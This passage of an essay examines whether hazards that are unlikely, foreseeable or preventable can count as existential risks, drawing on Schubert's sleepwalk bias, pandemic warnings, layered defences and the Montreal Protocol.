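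Price accepts that this is a reasonable point. He answers that we should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Those claims are disputed, but the reply is fair in the case of AI, because a person who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe isn't asking anyone to act on a minuscule probability. The reply doesn't solve the general problem, since a credible expert might one day raise the alarm about something with a chance of one in a trillion.

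There are two good reasons to set the threshold higher than that. First, arguments contain mistakes so often that nobody can tell a one in a trillion risk from a one in a billion risk. Second, at such small probabilities we can't tell whether a precaution will help or harm. Kent concedes that a collider might, with some very small probability, lead to a discovery that saves an enormous number of lives. If we take the tiny chance of disaster seriously, we have to take the tiny chance of such a discovery seriously too, and then we no longer know whether switching the collider off makes humanity safer.

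Price's principle also concerns when to take a danger seriously, which people can do long before anyone calls it existential. Investigating a one in a million risk of extinction may take little effort and be well worth doing. Announcing it to the public as an existential risk has other drawbacks, including the harm done by false alarms. Kent wanted laboratories to agree on acceptable limits in advance, and to have people with no stake in an experiment check whether it met them. A collider can go through such a review without anyone having to decide whether to class it with nuclear war as an existential risk.

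## Whether a predictable hazard can be existential

People who expect a disaster usually try to stop it, so the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on whether anyone sees it coming. This is the best argument for the objection about foresight. If a hazard must reach a minimum probability to count as an existential risk, and people reliably deal with the dangers they foresee, then a foreseen danger may be too unlikely to count.

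### Mechanism, timing and response

"Predictable" can mean that we know how a disaster would happen, when it would happen, or what people would do about it. Astronomers know how the Sun will expand and swallow the Earth, and roughly when, but nobody knows whether we will have descendants by then or what they would do about it. Epidemiologists can explain how a new respiratory virus would spread, but they can't say which year it will appear, and they can only guess how governments will respond.

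A hazard can be existential even if we know both its mechanism and its timing. For example, if all our descendants were still on Earth when the Sun engulfed it, their extinction would be premature by Greaves's standard, since they could have gone to live around other stars. That would be an existential catastrophe, even though astronomers had predicted it several billion years ahead. We don't worry about it because there is so much time to prepare, and because something else may well wipe us out first.

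Someone who says that a hazard isn't existential because we can see it coming is predicting what people will do once they see it.

### The case for expecting people to act

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that forecasts of disaster are usually too gloomy because forecasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid it. He calls this "sleepwalk bias". Marx expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted that the world would run out of resources, or that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Schubert thinks most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't acted with determination, though it is hard to tell whether people averted a disaster or it was never coming.

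Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Someone who sees oil reserves falling can extend the decline to zero, but a good forecaster would have to consider prices, drilling technology and substitutes. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. An engineer who says that a dam will burst this winter could mean either. If she meant it as a warning and the town repairs the dam, she wasn't wrong, but anyone who took it as a prediction will think she was.

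Schubert suspects that people may have a reason to blur the difference between predicting disaster if nobody acts and predicting that disaster is likely all things considered. The first prediction isn't very alarming, because everybody knows that somebody will do something. People may therefore make the second, much more alarming prediction in the hope that it will stop the disaster.

Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist, went much further. A reader replying to Schubert quoted his "law of slow-moving disasters", which holds that whenever humanity can see such a disaster coming, "we find a way to avoid it". Adams's examples are the famine Malthus forecast, global nuclear war, the end of oil and the American debt crisis. If the law were true, no slow hazard that people had foreseen could be existential, because the chance of catastrophe would be close to zero.

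Other readers pointed out that the examples are weaker than they look. Malthus said that the world would run out of food if the population grew without limit, and the population hasn't grown without limit. Adams's evidence on debt was that the deficit was shrinking, but a government with a shrinking deficit is still adding to its debt. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union fell apart peacefully, which surprised nearly everyone and was hardly something people had arranged to avoid a nuclear war. Adams also picked the examples himself. A fair test would need a representative sample of past warnings, and nobody in the discussion had one.

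Schubert doesn't endorse the law. He claims only that sleepwalk bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, and he accepts that other considerations might outweigh it and mean that we are too optimistic overall. He isn't sure that researchers on existential risk have the bias, since they have thought about the subject long enough to correct for it, or even overcorrect. He also warns against relaxing, because optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating too. People who expect someone to avert a disaster have less reason to help.

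He later added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- People can't tell whether it is coming. He gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example, and possibly artificial general intelligence.
- They can see it, but it isn't vivid enough to override more immediate concerns, especially for voters. His example is climate change.
- The people who would have to act are in conflict, as in 1914, or each of them leaves the work to the others, as with climate change.
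- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Only one of these, the inability to tell whether the disaster is coming, is a failure of foresight. The others can apply to a hazard that everybody knows about. Readers offered two cases where one would have expected people to act and they didn't. In 1914, diplomats had more than a month to stop a crisis from turning into a world war. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew still didn't fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, but that he thinks it happens less often than people believe.

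He also guesses that forecasters expect a similar amount of sleepwalking for every hazard, when the real amount varies a great deal. If so, we can't learn much about a particular hazard from general confidence in human ingenuity, and we have to check which of the conditions apply to it.

### A pandemic that people foresaw

In September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned governments about a similar pandemic. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had convened the board, a group of 15 political leaders, agency heads and experts, in 2018 to monitor how well the world was preparing for health emergencies. *A World at Risk* (2019), the board's report, describes "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The scenario was modeled on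 the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed as many as 50 million people. The world's population is now four times as large, and a similar disease could reach any part of the world in under 36 hours.

This was closer to a warning than a prediction. The Board gave no date or probability, and its death toll was for a disease like that of 1918, if one appeared. But it explained why the world wasn't ready. Only a third of countries had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty. The G7 governments had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build those capacities, but hadn't monitored whether they were keeping the promise. The Board complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments make an effort during an outbreak and forget about it afterwards. One of its targets for September 2020 was a United Nations exercise simulating the deliberate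 release of a lethal respiratory pathogen.

By that September, a real pathogen had killed close to a million people. In its *Press Statement on 'A World in Disorder', 2020 GPMB report* (2020), the Board called the response "a collective failure" to take pandemics seriously. In a foreword reproduced in The Elders' *COVID-19*, the Board's co-chairs wrote that the world had never been "so clearly forewarned" of such a danger or had such good means of dealing with it. According to BusinessLIVE's *Panel blames world disorder on politicians' failure to heed pandemic warnings* (2020), the Board found that a decade of calls for action had not brought the necessary changes.

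WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. The larger figure includes unreported COVID-19 deaths and deaths that occurred because the pandemic disrupted other health care.

COVID-19 came nowhere near ending humanity, since its 22 million deaths were about 0.3% of the world's population. But it is a clear counterexample to Adams's law, unless a pandemic doesn't count as a slow-moving disaster. Excluding pandemics is reasonable, because an outbreak can spread around the world in weeks, but it makes the law much less useful. The warnings had been coming for a decade, and if the law doesn't cover fast disasters with long warnings, it misses much of what we can foresee.

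Schubert's weaker claim still holds, because the Board's own report lists several outbreaks that preparation helped to contain. Nigeria quickly brought Ebola under control during the 2014 to 2016 epidemic, using a system it had already built. In 2018, India contained the deadly Nipah virus in Kerala, and South Korea contained what could have become its second outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease. South Korea's experience of the first outbreak probably helped, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

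Even a severe first experience may not be enough. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the Board concluded that the world was no safer from pandemics six years after COVID-19. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* reports that development aid for health had fallen back to its 2009 level, and that mpox vaccines had taken 24 to 27 months to reach poorer countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines.

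### Why our survival so far proves little

These failures were all survivable, and people have always dealt with the threats that could have killed everyone, but only survivors can keep a record. Suppose that some civilisations deal with every deadly threat they foresee, while others have only an even chance of dealing with each one, and any failure is fatal. After ten threats, about 1 in 1,000 of the careless civilisations would still exist. The survivors' historians would find the same unbroken run of escapes as the historians of a careful civilisation, and might well come up with something like Adams's law.

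We can take this argument too far. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can wonder about her luck only because every shot missed, but she would still be right to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose. Similarly, our survival may be some evidence that the risk has been low. But nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, and if they had carried a 1% chance of ending humanity in each of those years, we would still have had about a 45% chance of surviving until now. Few people would find a 1% annual risk reassuring, since it comes to 63% over a century.

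Foresight can still make a catastrophe much less likely, though humanity would lose just as much if it happened. Suppose a hazard would have a 10% chance of ending humanity this century if nobody acted, and people who see it coming remove nine-tenths of that risk. The remaining 1% is still a hundred times a threshold of 1 in 10,000. To get below that threshold, they would have to remove more than 99.9% of the original risk. This may be realistic for some hazards, and anyone who can show that it is has a good reason to drop the label, but that reason is the low remaining probability rather than the foresight itself.

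### Forecasts that change the outcome

Predicting how people will respond is difficult when the prediction itself affects them. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that takes up Schubert's argument, describes this problem. People who hear that a flood is likely may build dikes, which make the flood less likely to do damage. Most forecasts don't have this effect. The Sun burns hydrogen at the same rate whatever astronomers predict, and footballers still try to score when their team is the favourite.

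Suppose that a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that people do more to prevent it the more likely the official forecast makes it sound. Let q be the chance that the forecaster announces, and let the true chance be

0.4 × (1 − 0.9q).

The 0.9 means that a forecast of certain disaster would lead people to remove 90% of the risk. If the forecaster announces 40%, the true chance becomes

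0.4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.256,

or 25.6%. If she then revises her forecast to 25.6%, people relax a little and the chance goes up to 30.8%.

| Chance announced | True chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 25.6% | 30.8% |
| 29.4% | 29.4% |
| 40% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 4% |

Only one announcement is self-consistent. Setting the true chance equal to q gives q = 0.4 − 0.36q, so q = 0.4 / 1.36, or about 29%. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that such a number always exists if the true chance changes continuously with the announced one. If people respond all at once, there may be no such number. Suppose a government ignores any forecast of 30% or less, but acts on anything higher and cuts the risk from 40% to 5%. Then every forecast of 30% or less is too low, because the risk stays at 40%, and every higher forecast is too high,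 because the risk falls to 5%.

A gloomier forecast than the self-consistent one would make people safer. In the example, announcing that disaster was certain would cut the risk to 4%, but the forecast would then almost certainly be wrong. The essay's author thinks climate scientists face a similar dilemma, and that it helps explain why they sound gloomier in the media than in their papers. This is plausible, but the essay has no data on how scientists talk.

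A conditional forecast avoids the problem. The forecaster could say that the chance of disaster is 40% if people do nothing and 4% if they do everything they would do if disaster were otherwise certain. Her announcement may change what people do, but it doesn't change the chance of disaster given what they do, so both numbers remain correct. A government can also use them to see how much its efforts could achieve. If two forecasters disagree, conditional forecasts help show whether they disagree about the hazard itself or about how people will respond to it. The essay's author suspects that different expectations about the response explain some of the wide disagreement about AI.

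With conditional forecasts, we can check only one of the numbers. If people act and the disaster doesn't happen, we never find out whether 40% was right. Schubert's doubt about warnings also applies to a forecaster who gives only the 40%, because her listeners know that somebody will try to prevent the disaster. She is more likely to persuade them if she gives both numbers.

### Judging by outcome or by prior evidence

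People could at least say how each of these hazards would cause harm, but Greaves describes a case in which nobody could. You help somebody across a road. This slightly changes the timing of other people's lives, and so which children they have, and through a chain of such accidents it leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. If an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of most of the future's value, then helping that person was an existential catastrophe.

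That seems an odd label for a small kindness. Greaves also finds it "arguably a little strange", though she thinks it might be the right result. Calling it a catastrophe wouldn't mean that anyone should have spent a fortune preventing it, because for all anyone knew, leaving the person on the pavement was just as likely to end in tyranny. The label is odd because nobody could have predicted the outcome, so in this case, at least, more foresight would make it fit better.

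We could exclude the road-crossing by requiring that the event lead to the loss by a reasonably predictable route, much as courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm. Greaves thinks that anyone who adds this requirement has nearly adopted a different kind of definition, under which we judge an event by the evidence available beforehand instead of by how things turn out. The requirement would be better than counting only the harm that is part of the event itself. That would include the drownings in the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 and exclude the dictatorship that followed from crossing a road, but Greaves points out that it would also exclude human extinction, since most of what we would lose is the future that never happens.

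The two approaches give different answers about her dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow. If we judge by outcome, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the regime lasts, so people living under it can't be sure whether it is one. If we judge by prior evidence, it is an existential catastrophe from the start, even if the rebels later succeed.

Greaves prefers to judge by prior evidence, though she considers the other approach reasonable. She uses "evidence" to mean the information available to the person judging, so the answer can depend on who is judging and when. The probabilities are the ones this evidence supports, which may differ from the ones the person believes.

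Bad news can look like a catastrophe. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes for a successful rebellion until they discover the truth. Their expectations for the future then collapse, but the catastrophe was the takeover, because discovering that the dictatorship is permanent didn't make it so. Greaves therefore asks what an event would cause, not what we would infer from learning that it had happened.

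Past catastrophes are another difficulty. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing it happened doesn't lower the expected value any further. Greaves suggests using the evidence people had before it happened. Someone who finds this unsatisfying could use objective chances instead, like the chance President Kennedy had in mind when he put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Greaves thinks this alternative is reasonable, but it would require deciding which science's account of the world should supply the chances.

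Whether we judge catastrophes by outcome or by prior evidence matters less for hazards than for past events, because a risk concerns the future either way. Anyone who makes a permanent dictatorship less likely reduces existential risk on both approaches. To judge by evidence, we need to know only what would probably follow if an event happened, not that it will happen. The impact of an asteroid that nobody has spotted can still count as an existential catastrophe, because we know roughly what a large enough one would do.

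## Whether a preventable hazard can be existential

In one sense, nuclear war should be the easiest catastrophe to prevent, because a handful of governments could rule it out by dismantling their weapons. Few people expect them to do so soon, and nuclear war is on nearly every list of existential risks. When people say that a hazard isn't existential because we can prevent it, they may mean that we could prevent it or that we will, and a hazard we could prevent can be much more likely to occur than one we will.

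### Three probabilities for one hazard

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires an assumption about what people will do to stop it. The no-action risk is the probability if nobody does anything more. The expected-response risk is the probability given how people are likely to respond. The best-action risk is the probability if humanity does everything it can.

Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of ending humanity this century if nobody acts. A partial response would reduce this to 2%, and a strong one, the best humanity could manage, would reduce it to 0.1%. We think a strong response is 60% likely, a partial one 30%, and none 10%.

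| Response | Chance of this response | Risk that remains | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Partial | 30% | 2% | 0.60% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.66% |

The no-action risk is 10%, the expected-response risk is 1.66% and the best-action risk is 0.1%. Three people who agree about every fact could each quote a different one of these figures and think they disagree by a factor of up to a hundred.

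Someone who says "we'll almost certainly do something about this" is right, but about 60% of the total risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that nobody acts. This also affects what is worth working on. If we halved the chance of inaction and raised the chance of a strong response by the same amount, the total would fall by 30%, to about 1.17%. If we perfected the strong response so that it left no risk, the total would fall by less than 4%.

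Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are expected-response risks. He notes that people often estimate future risks by assuming "business as usual", and says his own figures would have been substantially higher if he had done the same. His 1 in 6 already allows for serious efforts to reduce the risks. Using the analogy of Russian roulette, he suggests that we were heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, or 1 in 3, but will remove one before we pull the trigger and might just have time to remove the other. He therefore also gives a rough no-action risk and hints at a best-action risk close to zero, though he doesn't put a number on it.

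In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), Ord puts the risk that humanity won't survive the coming century at roughly 1 in 6. That figure already includes the effect of people reacting to the danger. A reader who sees only the number might miss this and lower it because people will surely react, which would count the reaction twice.

The confusion may not matter much in Ord's case. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, suggests that such estimates may remain uncertain by orders of magnitude even after much research, which is far more than the factor of two between 1 in 3 and 1 in 6. The confusion matters more for a hazard like the one in the table, where the no-action risk is six times the expected-response risk.

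### Potential under the best policy

A more drastic way to exclude preventable hazards is to define existential risk on the assumption that humanity acts as well as it can. In a note to *The Precipice*, Ord considers measuring humanity's potential by how well we would expect things to go if it followed the best possible course of action. This fits how we talk about people, since we would say that a gifted student who will probably skip her exams still has her potential because she could sit them.

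Now apply the idea to the earlier example of a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, in which a free future was worth 100 and a lasting dictatorship 2. The takeover removed 97% of the future's expected value. But no dictator can rule if everybody refuses to obey. Suppose that if people did the best thing open to them, they would have a 95% chance of freeing themselves. Humanity's potential after the takeover is then

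0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 2 = 95.1.

The takeover has removed less than 5% of our potential, so it isn't an existential catastrophe even if the threshold is only a 50% loss. Yet there is a 99% chance that people will live under the regime permanently.

Greaves rejects the best-policy measure, which assumes that humanity will follow the best policy. She argues that many catastrophes worry people precisely because they don't expect humanity to follow anything like the best policy, so the measure excludes cases that the concept was supposed to cover.

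Extinction would still count, since an extinct humanity has no policies to choose from. But if we also measured the chance of extinction on the assumption that everybody would do their best, most of the hazards the field studies would no longer count, because nobody would fire a nuclear weapon or release an engineered virus. Hazards such as an asteroid big enough to cause extinction would remain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, no deflection method proposed so far would stop such an asteroid.

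Ord's note also mentions an even more generous measure, the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves doubts that this value would ever fall, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble even an extinct humanity. Both measures fail because they ignore how likely the good futures are, and a way to prevent a catastrophe is little comfort if hardly anyone will use it.

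### Who would have to act, and why they might not

Saying that humanity could prevent a hazard treats humanity as a single person who can make decisions. In practice, particular people have to act, and they need both the power and a reason to do so.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg classify man-made extinction risks partly by what the people causing the harm know and want. Sometimes they don't know they are causing harm, so they can't choose to prevent it. Builders, for example, used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it made people ill. In an accident, people knew that something could go wrong and failed to stop it. In a "commons risk", many people know about the damage but carry on because each gains from an activity that mostly harms others.

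A commons risk can persist even when everyone understands it. Suppose that 100 countries face the same danger, and each can spend 10 to prevent 100 in damage, spread evenly across all of them. If every country pays, each spends 10 and avoids 100 in damage. But a country acting only in its own interest will not pay, because its 10 saves it only 1, whatever the other 99 do. If every country reasons this way, none pays, even though together they could prevent the danger entirely for a tenth of the damage it would cause.

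The people best placed to prevent deliberate harm are the ones who want to cause it. For example, a terrorist group planning to release an engineered virus could easily choose not to. Wars are a mixed case, because both sides usually mean to do harm but would prefer some settlement they fail to reach. Blame can discourage people from creating risks, but as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, it also gives them a reason to hide the risks they have created.

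In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) treat existential risk as the product of a hazard, our vulnerability to it and our exposure to it. They note that some vulnerabilities exist only because nobody has acted to remove them. But they worry that researchers put too much faith in institutions, since some proposed remedies assume more rationality or competence than governments have. They add that a simple technical fix can do harm if politicians adopt it as a symbolic gesture and ignore the harder problems.

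An estimate of the expected-response risk has to include both humanity's ability to respond and its willingness, and COVID-19 shows how far the two can diverge. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord recalls that experts expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. He had also expected people to unite against a clear and present danger. They did at first, but within months they had divided along the usual national and political lines. He found later spending on defences against future pandemics disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States.

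### Three defences that all have to fail

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, for example by keeping a dangerous pathogen inside a laboratory. Response stops it from becoming global, for example by containing the first outbreak. Resilience keeps some people alive, and able to recover, after a global catastrophe. The survivors might be on remote islands, in submarines or in shelters with several years of food.

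Let c be the chance that the hazard gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past the response, and e the chance that it then defeats our resilience. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e.

Suppose that c is 40%, g is 25% and e is 10%. Then p, their product, is 1%. Halving any one of the three halves p, whatever its starting value, but the effect of subtracting a fixed amount depends on which one is reduced. Taking five percentage points off c would reduce p to 0.875%, while taking five off e would reduce it to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest asking which of the three we can most easily halve, and then halve again. Because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out, a large enough budget should usually be split among all three.

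In everyday speech, "preventable" refers only to the first layer. Prevention alone would have to reduce c from 40% to 0.4% to bring p from 1% down to 1 in 10,000. If we worked on all three layers, we would only need to make each failure about 4.6 times less likely, so that c was about 9%, g about 5% and e about 2%. That may be much easier. A hazard nobody can reliably prevent could therefore still fall below the threshold if we became good at containing and surviving it.

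The multiplication can mislead people who estimate each layer separately, because g and e are probabilities given that the earlier defences have already failed. A world that has failed to prevent a catastrophe may well be badly governed or at war, and then it will probably respond badly too. Suppose that governments cooperate half the time, in which case each layer has a 10% chance of failing, and that in the other half they don't, and each has a 50% chance. On average, each layer fails 30% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives

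0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

But the true risk is the average of the two cases,

0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.5³ = 6.3%,

which is more than twice as high. Nearly all of it comes from the half of the time when governments don't cooperate.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a real but much smaller accident of this kind. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision between two planes on a runway. Airports normally prevent such collisions by sending taxiing and departing planes along separate routes. That day, a terrorist attack on another airport had diverted so many planes that they blocked the separate route. Either event alone would have been much less deadly.

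### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of governments acting together to prevent a worldwide disaster. The treaty phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were common in refrigerators and spray cans. People had been using them without knowing that they damaged the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying this layer.

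Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without controls on ozone-destroying chemicals. Their model combined atmospheric chemistry, circulation and absorption of sunlight. They assumed that production of these chemicals would grow by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The hole that now opens over Antarctica each spring becomes a year-round loss over both poles.

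The most alarming result is that ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing by 2058. The collapse comes once changes in circulation have cooled the air enough to start the same chemical reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Someone watching only the tropical measurements would have seen little cause for concern for seventy years. By 2060, the summer radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

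Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the effect on plants, which absorb less carbon dioxide when ultraviolet radiation damages them. Researchers don't know exactly how sensitive plants are, so the team tried a range of values and found that without the protocol, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C by the end of this century.

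Both simulations describe what would have happened with no action. Young's team also assumed that CFC use would grow by 3% a year, as the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* explains. This means people would have kept making more CFCs every year even after noticing that they sunburned in half the time. In Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, Young says we can hope that we would never have reached the world he simulated. A weaker or later treaty would have been likely even if the Montreal negotiations had failed.

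But nobody could have counted on the strong response that followed. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Protocol to work as well as it has, though he admitted he had been naive about the politics. If an ozone specialist was surprised by the success, a reasonable estimate in 1987 would have included a fair chance of failure.

It is unclear whether even the simulated world would have been an existential catastrophe. The figures are for ozone, radiation, carbon and temperature, and no one can infer a probability of extinction from them. The damage would have been enormous, with many more skin cancers, much more warming and probably poorer harvests. But people can shade themselves and grow some food under cover, and they could have stopped making the chemicals at any point. In reality they did stop, and the ozone layer is now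 recovering as a result.

The definitions require the loss of most of the future's value. Suppose the damage had halved the value of human life for 200 years, after which the world recovered. That is equivalent to losing 100 good years. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another 10,000 years, the loss is 1%, and if it would have lasted a million, the loss is 0.01%. Even a 50% loss would have required damage that was close to permanent or that destroyed civilisation beyond repair.

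Perhaps ozone loss could have done that through famine and war. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, concludes that the possible consequences of environmental degradation easily justify efforts to prevent it, but that its plausibility as a cause of extinction is unclear. The review adds that a civilisation that avoids such disasters will be better able to deal with any threat that could kill everyone. This suggests that ozone loss was a potential global catastrophe and an existential risk factor. The case for calling it an existential risk on its own is weak, at least given what scientists now know. That possibility would have been harder to rule out in 1974, when nobody had simulated anything of the kind.

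So saving the ozone layer is not a clear example of people preventing an existential catastrophe, but it shows that governments can solve a worldwide commons problem, even one whose worst effects were decades away.

### Averted disasters that look like false alarms

When a response to a hazard works well, people see little harm and may think the warning was exaggerated. Scientists warned about what would happen to the ozone layer without controls. Controls were adopted, and most people alive today have never noticed any harm from the ozone hole, so they could naturally conclude that the scientists had exaggerated.

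Suppose we hear a warning and think it equally likely to be sound or exaggerated. Without action, the chance of disaster is 90% if the warning is sound and 10% if it is exaggerated. If nobody acts and no disaster happens, we should then think there is only a 10% chance that the warning was sound, because that outcome was nine times as likely if it was exaggerated.

Suppose instead that people act and remove 99% of the risk. The chance of disaster is then 0.9% if the warning was sound and 0.1% if it was exaggerated. If nothing happens again, the probability that the warning was sound falls only from 50% to 49.8%. After a strong response, the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence of whether the response was necessary.

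This also helps people who raised false alarms. A priest who performs a rite every night to make the Sun rise can point out that it has risen every time. When a disaster doesn't happen, we need separate evidence of what would have happened without people's efforts before we accept their claim that they saved us or conclude that they wasted our time.

For ozone, the evidence is good. Laboratory measurements and atmospheric observations both support the link between CFCs and ozone loss, so the case doesn't rest on the simulations alone. The weakest part of the case is the economic assumption that production would have grown by 3% a year for decades. Slower growth would have meant less damage by 2065, but the chemicals would still have done harm.

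Ord distinguishes between risks that people have lowered and risks that they have discovered were lower all along. He thinks both have happened with climate change, because efforts to cut emissions reduced the risk and better evidence made an extreme response of the climate to those emissions look less likely. The original warning may have been right if our efforts lowered the risk, but if new evidence shows the risk was always lower, the warning was too pessimistic, though it may still have been reasonable at the time. Readers who are told only that "the risk has gone down" can't tell which of these happened, or whether it is safe to stop those efforts.

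### Whether the word should imply that we are helpless

Some people would still reserve "existential" for hazards that we can't readily stop. To them, the word implies a threat that remains whatever we do, so using it for a problem with a known solution seems melodramatic and discouraging. If engineers know how to fix something, it may be more helpful to say what the repair will cost and who should pay for it. People who regard AI safety as an engineering problem sometimes reason this way.

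This makes some sense as advice about what to emphasise, but as a rule for deciding what counts as existential, it would reserve the word for the hazards where it is least useful. A nearby gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from space, might kill everyone on Earth, but nobody could do anything about one at present, so it hardly matters what we call it. A category like existential risk is useful mainly because it helps us direct attention and money to where they might prevent a disaster. If Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are right that we should look for the probabilities we can most easily halve, the hazards most worth singling out will often be the preventable ones.

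The rule also depends on what "readily" means. If it means only that a solution exists, the rule has the same fault as measuring potential under the best policy, and it excludes nuclear war. If it means that people will almost certainly carry out the solution, the risk given the expected response is already low, and a minimum probability would exclude the hazard without a separate rule about prevention.

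Doctors call appendicitis life-threatening, although an operation cures nearly everyone who gets to hospital in time. Patients usually take this as a reason to go to hospital, not as a sign that they are doomed. Once the patient has recovered from the operation, doctors stop using the phrase. Death was as preventable before the operation as after it, but much more likely.

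## What wide use does to the word and to public debate

Calling a hazard existential might do enough harm that we should avoid the word, even if the hazard is likely enough and bad enough to qualify. People who worry about this usually say that wide use "dilutes" the word, but they use "dilution" for at least four complaints, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Complaint | What would show it |
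|---|---|
| The meaning broadens | People apply the word to milder problems than they used to, and listeners infer less from it |
| False alarms cost trust | People who have heard warnings that came to nothing respond less to the next one |
| Attention leaves other harms | People who hear about existential risk worry less about present problems, or spend less on them |
| Alarm paralyses people | People who hear the word do less than people who hear a milder description of the same hazard |

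Some evidence from weather warnings suggests that false alarms reduce trust, but the findings are mixed. There is little evidence that the meaning of "existential" has broadened, and most of the evidence on attention and paralysis goes against the complaint that wide use harms public debate. Almost none of these studies tested the word itself.

### More uses and looser uses

People use the phrase "existential threat" more than they used to. The Week's *Our dangerous addiction to political hyperbole* traces it in Google's database of books, where it first appeared in the late 1950s, stayed rare until the early 1980s, and then climbed steeply until 2008, when the data ended. The GDELT Project's *We're Talking More And More About 'Existential Threats' Since 2014* measured the phrase's airtime on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News from July 2009. It rose steadily on all three channels after 2014, and much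 of the early increase was about the Islamic State.

By 2019 the phrase "existential threat" was common enough to annoy people. Foster (2019), in *The Existential Threat of Existential Threat Rhetoric*, calls it trite, hyperbolic and alarmist. John Bolton, the US national security adviser at the time, had called the national debt an existential threat.

But the counts measure how often people use the phrase, not what they mean by it. Television presenters would also use it more if there were more wars to report, or if they had replaced "mortal danger" with the newer phrase. To find a change in meaning, we have to look at what people apply the phrase to.

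Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, describes how psychology's words for harm, such as "trauma", "bullying" and "addiction", have spread "horizontally" to new kinds of cases and "vertically" to milder ones. "Existential" would spread horizontally if people who once used it only for invasions began using it for debts, and vertically if people who once used it for threats that could end a country began using it for threats that would leave the country poorer.

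Horizontal creep is weak evidence that the word has been diluted, because its everyday sense already covers firms as well as countries. Vertical creep would be more worrying, because the word would then cover cases in which nothing is likely to stop existing. Bolton's remark may be an example, since few people expect the United States to disappear because of its debt. Another possible example, from an article in HSToday, is that people on the American right often describe social change as an existential threat to the national heritage. Whether that is an exaggeration depends on what one thinks the heritage consists of.

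*The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* (Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, 2023) measures the vertical creep of "trauma" by checking how severe the surrounding words are. According to *The concept creep of mental illness*, a summary of a talk, "trauma" moved into less severe contexts between 1970 and 2019 in a collection of psychology abstracts. But "anxiety" and "depression" moved into more severe ones, both in the abstracts and in everyday American English. So we can't assume that words for bad things always weaken over time, and nobody seems to have done this kind of study for "existential".

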